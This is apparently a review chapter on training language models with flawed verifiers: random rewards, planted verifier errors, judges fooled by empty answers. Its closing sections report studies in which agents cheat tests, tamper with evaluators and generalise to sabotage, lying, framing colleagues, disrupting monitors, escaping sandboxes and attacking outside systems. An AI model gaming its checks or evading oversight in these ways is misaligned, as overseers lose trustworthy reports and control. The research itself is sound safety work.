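Shao and colleagues reported the gains, and the range for AIME 2025 covers every reward they used except the correct one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, some of which it could hardly have understood without recalling the missing text. On LiveMathBench, a newer collection, it completed none of the truncated problems and answered 2% correctly. The two AIME exams make the most useful comparison because they come from the same competition a year apart. The gain was smaller on the exam written after the model's training data ended, but on a test this small, 10.2 points is about three problems.

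Wu and colleagues tested the explanation directly with RandomCalculation, a benchmark of generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, with marginal gains on five-step problems that faded on ten-step ones. Reversed rewards made performance collapse.

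The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the runs differed in how much detail the reward carried as well as in whether it was correct. Answers such as 8586.00036544592 are almost impossible to match exactly, so the correct reward gave partial credit for being close. For example, an answer that was off by 0.5 when the correct value was 100 earned about 0.75. The random reward was always 0 or 1.

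Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside the model. They took a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with spurious rewards and restored some of the weights in layers 18 to 20 to their values before that training. On MATH-500 questions that the model had got wrong before training and right afterwards, accuracy fell from 98% to 86%. On LiveMathBench, accuracy stayed at 70%. This suggests that these middle layers help the model retrieve something specific to MATH-500, the older benchmark.

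It is less clear that the model is recalling memorised answers. Yan and colleagues treated every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, which would include any the model got right by reasoning better. In the restoration test, the model already answered 78% of these questions correctly before spurious training, which means that many were within its reach. They also treated MinervaMath as contaminated, although Wu and colleagues found that the model could complete only 0.37% of the benchmark's problems. Part of the supporting evidence, a fall in the model's uncertainty about the answers, comes from training with incorrect rewards instead of random ones.

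In a more selective test, Yan and colleagues weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 only when a detector classified a question as leaked. This made 19 of the 128 newly correct MATH-500 answers wrong again. Accuracy on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench did not change because the detector classified none of their questions as leaked. Retrieval through these neurons was therefore necessary for about 15% of the newly correct MATH-500 answers, although a stronger intervention might have reversed more.

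Memorisation and clipping can also work together. Wu and colleagues point out that a memorised answer consists of high-probability tokens, which clipping favours.

### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help models that are already good at the training problems. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training. That run became unstable around step 150. The model also improved with clipping, whereas ordinary Llama models got worse in experiments by Shao and colleagues. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version but may have seen the same benchmarks, did not make similar gains. When Chen and colleagues trained the larger version on difficult AIME problems, its accuracy fluctuated without meaningful improvement.

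These results show that contamination is not enough to produce a gain. It is unclear from them whether a gain can occur without contamination, because Chen and colleagues report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both models used to build R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

Their mathematical account also explains less than it seems to. It measures the advantage that correct solutions lose when a coin toss replaces the verifier, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a group of *G* solutions, *n* of them correct, the average loss is

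*n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*

For a group of 16 solutions, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, so a strong policy loses less than a middling one. The loss is also 1.75 if only two are correct. In every case, it equals the entire advantage that accurate verdicts would have given the correct solutions. The formula can help explain why random rewards disturb a strong policy less than a middling one, but not why they would improve it.

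### Gains on problems the model cannot have memorised

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found large gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic word problems, which rules out memorised test answers as the only cause. They used OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published copies of the model saved at many points in its original training. That training began with general web text and ended with mid-training, a stage that used a smaller, curated mixture including task-focused data.

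| Copy of the model | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the web-text stage | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Early in mid-training | 13.5% | not given here | 26.8 points |

The second gain came from four of eight runs, which reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. It was also the largest among 12 copies from mid-training, whose average changes with random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Only three of the copies gained more than 10 points on average.

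Chance alone can raise an average score. Suppose random updates shift the log-odds of a correct answer by 3, up in half the runs and down in the other half. A policy that starts at 13.5% then ends at either 76% or 1%, and the average across runs rises by about 25 points. For a policy that starts near 50%, the same shifts would barely change the average, so chance cannot explain the gain that Shao and colleagues found.

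The quality of the sampled solutions, on which Chen and colleagues base their account, cannot fully explain why random rewards change some policies much more than others. Mao and colleagues trained both copies on the same stored outputs with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each, and the later copy gained more. With outputs written by the earlier copy, the average gain was 0.6 points for the earlier copy and 4.5 for the later one. With outputs written by the later copy, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7.

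The prompt also affected the scores. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced every training question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. None of the training questions were solvable, so the policy probably became better at using skills it already had. The researchers acknowledge that it may only have learned to produce its answers more reliably.

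The conflict with the RandomCalculation results may be smaller than it looks. The two studies used different models and problems. Even in the most favourable case Mao and colleagues found, half the runs did not reach high accuracy. Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute over the three explanations unresolved.

### Wrong labels that were partly right

A separate problem is that some labels researchers treat as incorrect may be correct. If the answer key has 1/2 and the majority answer is 0.5, a faulty answer checker can class 0.5 as an incorrect label. Training on that label then rewards correct solutions.

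Zhu and Kang (2026) found that training labels described in earlier work as entirely wrong included some correct ones. They verified the labels again, removed the correct ones and repeated the training. The resulting model scored roughly 8% to 10% lower in mathematics than one trained on correct labels. These findings undercut claims that a policy learns almost as well from wrong labels as from correct ones, but they do not affect the random-reward results, because random rewards do not depend on labels.

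### Controls for experiments with noisy verifiers

A gain from random rewards shows how much of the improvement would have happened without informative verdicts, not that the policy tolerates verifier errors. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains 29.1 points from correct rewards and 21.4 from random ones, so accurate verdicts add only 7.7 points. If a noisy verifier raised the score by 25 points, it would capture 86% of the full gain but only 3.6 of those 7.7 points, or 47%. The second percentage is a fairer measure of tolerance, although it assumes that the two effects simply add up. The correction would hardly matter for the OLMo copy that gained 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones.

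An experiment on verifier noise therefore needs a random-reward run with the same model, prompts and training settings. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such baselines, along with tests on several model families. Newly written or generated problems guard against memorisation, but the OLMo results show that the random-reward run is still needed.

The starting score needs to be measured with equal care. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse when they put each question in the official chat template, a fixed text format for conversations. Much of its apparent gain from training only brought it back to the untrained model's score without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the model's performance by 19.4% without any training. Chandak,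 Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers with official or standardised ones. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a good prompt.

Finally, researchers should run each setting several times and report the average. When the later OLMo copy trained on the earlier copy's outputs, its best run reached 80.0%, but the average gain was 4.5 points. Choosing the best run by its test accuracy brings back information about the correct answers, which the random reward was meant to exclude.

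## Training with errors the model can learn to trigger

Random errors give a policy nothing to exploit, because no feature of an output makes a false approval more likely. Many real verifiers make systematic errors, such as approving almost any answer that opens with a certain phrase. A false positive is *exploitable* if it depends on a feature that the policy produces often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitable errors can stop learning early or destroy abilities the policy already had, even if they were very rare when the developer tested the verifier. Some systematic errors do little harm, though, and researchers can explain these outcomes after a run much better than they can predict them.

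### How a rare error spreads

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase. When training begins, only 1% of the policy's outputs are wrong answers with that phrase. The run might then develop as follows.

| | Start | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong answers with the phrase | 1% | 40% | 69% |
| Other wrong answers | 79% | 30% | 1% |
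| Average reward | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| False-positive rate | 1.3% | 57% | 99% |
| Youden's J | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

The policy learns the phrase most easily from problems it cannot solve. If one answer in a group for such a problem contains the phrase, it earns the group's only reward, so the update strongly reinforces it. Unlike a solution, the phrase works on every problem, and the same weights produce all the answers, so the policy also starts using it on problems it could have learned to solve.

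By the late stage, the verifier accepts all eight answers in 92% of groups. These groups contribute nothing to the update, so the share of correct answers has stopped rising. The policy looks nearly perfect to a developer who monitors the reward, but only 30% of its answers are correct.

The initial J of 0.99 does not indicate this, and a test before training may miss the phrase. If one output in 10,000 contains it, a test on 1,000 outputs has a 90% chance of missing it. A training run with 500 steps and 256 outputs per step draws 128,000 outputs, so about 13 would contain the phrase even if it never became more common. A larger test would probably find the phrase, but the measured error rate would still be tiny.

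### Planted errors in decimal arithmetic

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied these dynamics in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by planting errors in a perfect verifier. The task was decimal arithmetic, with questions such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute every answer, so they could track the policy's true accuracy alongside its reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, sampling four answers per question and never repeating a question.

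The table shows *pass@1*, the share of single attempts that are correct, on 500 new questions.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a certain LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that lack the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
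| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| *Before training* | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Egashira and colleagues call the mildest outcome *delay*, in which accuracy lags behind a run with a perfect verifier but eventually reaches a similar level. Regular false negatives had this effect. When the verifier rejected correct answers with the LaTeX marker, the policies first stopped using the marker and then learned normally. Even a verifier that rejected every correct answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. The arithmetic improved in both cases, but the outputs would not suit a developer who wanted readable English answers.

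In some of these runs, false negatives may have done more than delay learning. OLMo finished 9 points lower when the verifier rejected answers without the marker, and 13.5 points lower with random false negatives. The experiment does not show that further training would have closed those gaps. With a real rule-based mathematics checker, Gupta and Joshi report a final score of 51.82, compared with 54.46 after researchers repaired the checker's false negatives.

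In a *plateau*, accuracy rises but settles well below the level that a perfect verifier allows. A verifier that accepted answers close to the true value produced this result. By about step 50 its false-positive rate was nearly 100%, so almost every answer earned the reward and training no longer favored more exact answers. The "Certainly" error also led to a plateau. The policy began its answers with the word and then usually did the arithmetic correctly, but getting more answers right would have added little reward.

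The "python" error caused a *collapse*, in which accuracy falls during training. The policy learned to write a short program, which it could not run, and invent the output. For the question above, whose answer is 79.637, one such response gave −33.054. The policy could have earned the same reward by adding the word "python" to its ordinary solutions, but it learned the behaviour that usually goes with the word.

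The difference between a plateau and a collapse is even clearer when each policy gets 16 attempts per question. The Qwen policy trained with the "Certainly" error answered 90.0% of the questions correctly at least once, close to the 91.0% reached after training with a perfect verifier. The policy trained with the "python" error did so for 4.0%, down from 86.2% before training.

### Conditional advantage

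To explain why one word led to a plateau and the other to a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measure how well the behaviour around a trigger fits the real task. They sample outputs before training and compute the advantage that each would receive from a perfect verifier. The *conditional advantage* of a trigger *t* is the average over the outputs that contain it:

*C*(*t*) = (1/|*S*|) × sum of *A*\*(*y*) over the outputs *y* in *S*

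Here *S* is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, |*S*| is their number, and *A*\* is the advantage under the perfect verifier. In a group of eight with two correct answers, the advantages are again +1.73 for correct answers and −0.58 for wrong ones. A phrase that appears in both correct answers and one wrong answer then has a conditional advantage of +0.96, while a phrase that appears only in wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

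The researchers then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. They chose phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's outputs. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase in otherwise normal solutions |
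| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase in otherwise normal solutions |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the prompt instead of answering |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To solve the problem without the phrase |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause plateaus whether they were common or rare. They spread along with correct solutions until nearly every output contained them and earned the reward. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common at the start. Rarer ones tended to disappear, and training then went almost as well as with a perfect verifier. This is probably because correct answers earn the same reward as a trigger phrase, so if correct answers are much more common at the start, they can spread first and displace it.

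Gupta and Joshi summarise this result as a loss of accuracy that follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. The four runs do not fit a simple product. The product is −0.017 for "reason step by", where the policy collapsed, and −0.008 for "let me verify", where training was almost unaffected. The two runs with positive products, +0.011 and +0.033, both plateaued. Egashira and colleagues treat frequency and conditional advantage as separate factors. Frequency affects whether the trigger spreads, and conditional advantage affects both whether it spreads and what happens to accuracy if it does.

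The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" earned a false approval only 80% of the time, neither policy collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policies did not exploit the error. A simple explanation is that an invented program output earned an average reward of 0.8 or 0.5, while a correct answer always earned 1, so solving the problem earned more reward once the policy could do it often enough. Conditional advantage cannot explain the result, because it uses the verdicts of a perfect verifier and so does not depend on how often the trigger works.

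### What the arithmetic experiments leave open

A planted trigger is much simpler than most real flaws. It is a known word or numerical range, it usually works every time, and it works on every question. The arithmetic questions are also all of one type, so a policy can learn a single behavior for the whole task. The phrase experiments provide little evidence about very rare triggers, because even the rarest phrase occurred in about 5% of outputs.

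Within this setting, the main results held across three random seeds and two other training algorithms. They also held for a model with 32 billion weights, although it trained for only 250 steps.

The same verifier error can affect models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the "python" error had no effect on it. But when the verifier accepted approximate answers, this model usually collapsed, whereas the two base models had reached a plateau. Egashira and colleagues also combined the "Certainly" error with the rejection of English answers. In one version, this only delayed Qwen, because it switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly", while OLMo collapsed completely.

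Reducing a verifier's error rate can make the trained policy less accurate. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues took the range of approximate answers that the verifier accepted and removed the half on one side of the true value. The new verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but the policies trained with it were less accurate, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided range taught the policies to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

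### A judge that approved empty answers

In some experiments, researchers discovered the trigger only because a policy learned to produce it during training. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged each response, given the question and the reference answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of the trained policy's responses consisted only of the same short opener, which announced a line of reasoning but gave none. Nearly all the others were similar. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

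This judge would have looked reliable on an ordinary test, because its agreement with human markers on 500 normal answers was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Zhao and colleagues later tested several judges with ten kinds of empty response, including opening phrases and single punctuation marks, on five sets of questions.

| Judge | Agreement with people on normal answers | Empty responses accepted, on average |
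|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% |

A developer who chose between the two Qwen judges by their agreement with people would have picked the one that accepted five times as many empty responses. The researchers suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own answer, ignoring the response. The 72-billion-parameter judge's results on GSM8K support this, since its acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero without the question. But on a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is at best partial.

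The collapse was observed in a single run, which can't show how often it would happen, but a later experiment used ten random seeds. Gupta and Joshi report that in *AdvJudge-Zero* (2026) by Li, Wu and Liu, five of ten policies trained against a yes-or-no judge on MATH problems collapsed. Most of these ended up producing empty outputs, a habit that became entrenched within about 170 steps. With only ten runs from one pairing of policy and judge, the underlying rate of collapse could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The result does show that training the same policy against the same judge can either proceed normally or collapse, depending on chance.

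### Exploits that look like solutions

A policy can also exploit a verifier with outputs that resemble real attempts. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) by Helff and colleagues, in which a model has to find a rule that explains labelled examples. Suppose 4, 10 and 16 are labelled "yes" and 3 and 7 are labelled "no". The intended answer might be "even numbers are yes". But the checker tested only whether the answer predicted the right labels, so a list stating that 4, 10 and 16 are "yes" would also pass.

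One model trained with reinforcement learning listed labels in this way on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In a training run, the reward and the policy's true performance began to diverge at about step 250, and by step 500 they were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. True performance stopped improving but did not collapse. The checker, a deterministic program, made no mistakes about the labels, but it failed because predicting the labels is easier than finding the rule.

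Process reward models create similar opportunities when their scores are the only reward. Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy on such scores, and it earned high rewards with almost no correct answers, but it could solve very few of the problems to begin with. Gupta and Joshi cite *VeriGate* (2026), in which Agrawal, Liu and Huang used a process reward model as the reward for a policy with 1.5 billion weights. The policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.11% to 31.16% while its reward rose. This policy could have earned rewards by solving problems, so a lack of ability does not explain the drop.

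### Leaky tests that did little measurable harm

Unit tests for code also produce consistent false positives, because a test suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang measured the effect of these errors by training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks with two different rewards. One reward required a program to pass the original tests, about three per task, and the other required it to pass a separate set of about 105 generated tests per task. Zhang did five runs of 400 steps with each reward and kept everything else the same.

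The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. The policies trained with them were only 0.20 points behind on 292 tasks not used in training, all scored with the larger test sets (90% confidence interval for the gap, −0.42 to +0.74 points).

The gap is small in absolute terms, but the policies gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on the other held-out set, so a true loss of 0.74 points would be a substantial part of the improvement. Zhang had decided in advance to accept any loss below 1.5 points, a margin nearly as large as some of these gains. The result rules out a collapse and a large loss of accuracy, but not a modest slowdown in learning.

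Unlike in the empty-answer run, the false positives did not spread. They made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Two other small models showed no increase either, even in new runs of 800 steps, although the test for one of them would probably have missed a rise of about four percentage points.

In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so the update reinforced only wrong programs. But the faults in the tests seem to have had no common feature that the policy could exploit across tasks. On the task with the largest persistent fault, the 55 programs that Zhang's audit confirmed as wrong were all different, and a search found no signs of deliberate tricks. The untrained models already made most of the same errors. Zhang concludes that training rewarded existing mistakes and did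 not teach the policy to exploit the tests.

Wrong reference answers are another regular error that a policy cannot easily exploit, because each one rewards a particular answer to a particular question. They can still do harm. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhu and Kang's experiments, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points even when only 10% of the labels were wrong.

### How far the outcome can be predicted

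In the harmful runs, the verifier wrongly approved a behaviour that the policy could find and reuse on many problems. Accuracy stalled if the policy could still solve the task while producing that behaviour, such as writing "Certainly", and collapsed if the behaviour replaced the solution, such as giving an empty answer. The damage was usually smaller when the policy could not find the trigger or when the trigger worked on only one problem.

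These conditions are easier to check after a run than before it. To compute a conditional advantage, a developer must already suspect a trigger and have true verdicts on a sample of outputs. The judge in the run by Zhao and colleagues failed on a kind of response that nobody had thought to test. A developer could search for such triggers in advance, but the policy may still find one that the search missed.

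Developers can sometimes predict where a verifier will give false positives. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the larger test set. This share strongly predicted which tasks would produce false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but it was much less useful for predicting the resulting harm. On new tasks with leaky tests, the policies trained with the original tests did 1.6 points worse in one model family and 1.4 points better in another.

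It is also hard to predict when a policy will start exploiting an error. According to Gupta and Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted eight biases in rubric-based judges. Policies exploited six of the eight, after 68 to 478 training steps, and generally took longer when the bias was less related to the task. A trial run of 100 steps would have missed some of these exploits.

Gupta and Joshi also point out that exploitable errors have no mathematical model like the one for random errors, so developers have to rely on trial runs. If half of all runs collapse, as in the ten-seed experiment, a single trial has a 50% chance of looking safe, and three trials have a one-in-eight chance of all looking safe.

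## Models that cheat on their tests, and whether the habit carries over

In most of the runs described so far, a policy could influence its verifier only through the text of its answer. An agent that works on a computer can also read, change and delete files, sometimes including the tests that determine its reward. It can then cheat by looking up the expected solution or altering the tests. Researchers at Anthropic have found that models trained where cheating is rewarded can go on to deceive people or attack other systems. Findings differ on how far the habit carries over, which may depend on the model and on whether a task looks like a test.

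### When the policy can change the check

Suppose an agent has to repair a program and earns a reward of 1 if a test suite passes. If the agent can replace the suite with one that always passes, the verifier accepts every output from then on. Its true-positive and false-positive rates are both 1, so Youden's J is zero, however thorough the original tests were. Adding test cases could catch faulty programs that the original suite misses, but it wouldn't stop the agent from replacing the suite.

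An agent that copies a leaked reference solution submits a correct program. The tests are right to accept it if the developer wants only working code, but the acceptance is a false positive if the developer wants to measure or train the ability to write that code. The developer can't detect this from the program alone and has to examine how the agent produced it.

Gupta and Joshi describe two 2026 studies in which models could overwrite their evaluator during training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and colleagues found that two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, and that the true performance of those two stopped improving. The researchers also trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating, before reinforcement learning. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Too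 few models were tested to show that the examples made cheating more common, but the results do show that a model can pick up the habit from data in which cheating is rare.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, by Wu and Tang, the model being trained first tried to tamper with its evaluator and failed, then tampered less for a while. Its later attempts succeeded, most readily when honest solutions seldom earned a reward. Phi-4-mini, a small language model, ended up cheating in 99.9% of its outputs and solving only 1.2% of problems on a single attempt. A developer who saw the early decline could have wrongly concluded that the problem had gone away.

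### How often agents open planted solutions

Detecting this kind of cheating usually requires a person or another model to read through what the agent did. To avoid this, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted a folder containing the reference solution and tests in each of 89 programming and system tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which an agent works by typing commands. Software recorded every time an agent read or changed one of these files. Five models attempted each task once under each of five instructions. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the files.

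| Model | No warning | Avoid any vulnerability | Avoid any information leak | Do not access solutions or tests | Do not read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

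For the four models other than Gemini, the combined rate was 33% without a warning, 18% with the most general warning, 4% with a warning that mentioned a leak, and about 1% with an instruction that specified what to avoid. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic, because a developer who knew about a particular flaw could fix it.

Gemini's rate was higher with the general warning than without one. With only one run per task, the increase could be due to chance, but if the warning had halved Gemini's rate as it did the other models', the drop would have been hard to miss. Even a precise prohibition did not always work. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the instruction forbade reading the files but perhaps not running them.

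These rates could understate or overstate cheating. The software detects only cheating that involves the planted files, so Roth and colleagues describe the rates as a lower bound. But it also flags an agent that opens a file and does not use it. The notice in the folder, as printed in the paper, describes the files but does not forbid reading them, so an agent that was given no warning broke no explicit rule by opening them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without it. The benchmark counts that run the same as one in which the agent conceals what it did.

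Agents given the general warning cheated more often on harder tasks. Half of the first accesses to the files came in the first quarter of a run, which suggests that many agents found them while exploring rather than turning to them after a long honest attempt.

A model's cheating rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rate on another. Roth and colleagues ran the four models other than Gemini on ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by violating the task's specification, and all four cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another benchmark for cheating, none of them cheated on more than 2%. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on the planted files but least often on ImpossibleBench. Gupta and Joshi cite another benchmark, for agents that use tools, where 13 frontier models had rates from 0% to 22.3%.

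Warnings also work less well in some settings. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as near-duplicates that leak information. Judges classed between 20.8% and 76.1% of submissions as cheating, depending on the model, and a prompt that stressed validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. An agent can easily recognise that a folder of solutions is off limits, but it may not see a leak in its data as a shortcut, or may not connect it with a general request for valid work.

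### When cheating distorts a capability score

Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. Scoring those runs as successes could overstate the model's ability, and scoring them as failures could understate it, because the model may or may not have been able to do the tasks honestly.

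*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. But in the study by Roth and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files less often than GLM-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

### From cheating to other misconduct

Running a benchmark doesn't change the model's weights, but it can still affect later runs if the agent keeps a memory. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), an earlier study, planted exploits in games and found that agents that kept their memory between games tended to cheat again once they had started.

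Training a model on some exploits can lead it to use others more often. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models cheated significantly more often with exploits that the researchers had kept out of the training data, whether or not the prompt asked them to cheat.

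A more serious possibility is that cheating leads to other kinds of misconduct. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents added to its training data, and then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved badly in evaluations unrelated to those tasks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* lists deception and sabotage among the results. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, because training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in general.

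The effect depended on what the model had been told about cheating. Strict instructions against cheating made sabotage and lying more likely, according to The Decoder's headline. Telling the model that cheating was acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, almost eliminated the most blatant misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's press report *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. Anthropic already uses the technique in training Claude, according to the same report.

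A likely explanation is that the instruction changes what the model learns from a reward. If the verifier rewards cheating that the prompt forbids, each successful cheat also trains the model to disobey, which doesn't happen when the prompt permits cheating. Earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues, which Astral Codex Ten describes, found a similar pattern. A model trained to write insecure code became harmful in general, but not if the user had asked for the code for a cybersecurity class.

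This is consistent with the finding that warnings usually reduced access to the planted files, because those models' weights were fixed and they couldn't learn from rewards to ignore the warning. A warning that works at answer time may therefore backfire in training if the verifier keeps rewarding the forbidden behaviour.

Højmark and colleagues say that permission partly reduces the problem but can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere. They cite *Conditional misalignment* (2026), whose subtitle states that common interventions can hide misconduct behind contextual triggers. A model might then behave well in most tests but badly in situations that resemble its training.

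### Repeating the experiment on open models

Outside researchers can't repeat Anthropic's experiment exactly because they don't have Claude's weights or the company's training environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom built a version from open components at the UK AI Security Institute, which they describe in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion on programming-contest problems where the models could cheat the tests.

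When the prompt described the exploits but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most settings. When the models knew about the exploits only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows how often the Olmo models then misbehaved in three of the six evaluations, with two runs for each model.

| Model and run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor | Gave misaligned answers to alignment questions | Average of six evaluations |
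|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 5.5% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 3 32B, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 3 32B, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 1.5% | 5.7% |

In the first run, more than four fifths of the total comes from a single test, in which a model could frame a colleague. Cheating therefore led to some serious misconduct, but not to the consistent pattern across evaluations that the researchers were looking for.

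To measure how much misconduct came from the rest of the training, they also trained the same models in the same way with the exploits disabled. The increase over this control was significant for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model but less clear for the smaller one, whose misconduct had also risen in the control run. For two of the four models, the documents alone had raised misconduct before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model.

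These mixed results do not refute the original study. The two GPT-OSS models that never learned to cheat from the documents provide no evidence about what cheating leads to. The other runs differed from Anthropic's in the model, the environments, the instruction training and how the evaluations were scored, and any of these differences could have weakened the effect. But the experiment shows that cheating in training does not reliably produce broad misconduct in every model, which limits how far one can generalise from Claude.

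### Misconduct where a task looks graded

In Anthropic's second study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model, of the same class as Claude Opus, on 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable, many more than in the first study. They call the result Hacker-Opus and consider it a plausible stand-in for what normal training might produce if Anthropic had not worked to prevent and detect cheating.

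In simulated cybersecurity evaluations, Hacker-Opus left its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. In one simulation, the researchers had told it that no targets outside the evaluation were in scope, but it attacked an outside system even after describing that system as real. In other tests it was willing to tamper with its own reward, tried to evade safety monitoring, and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

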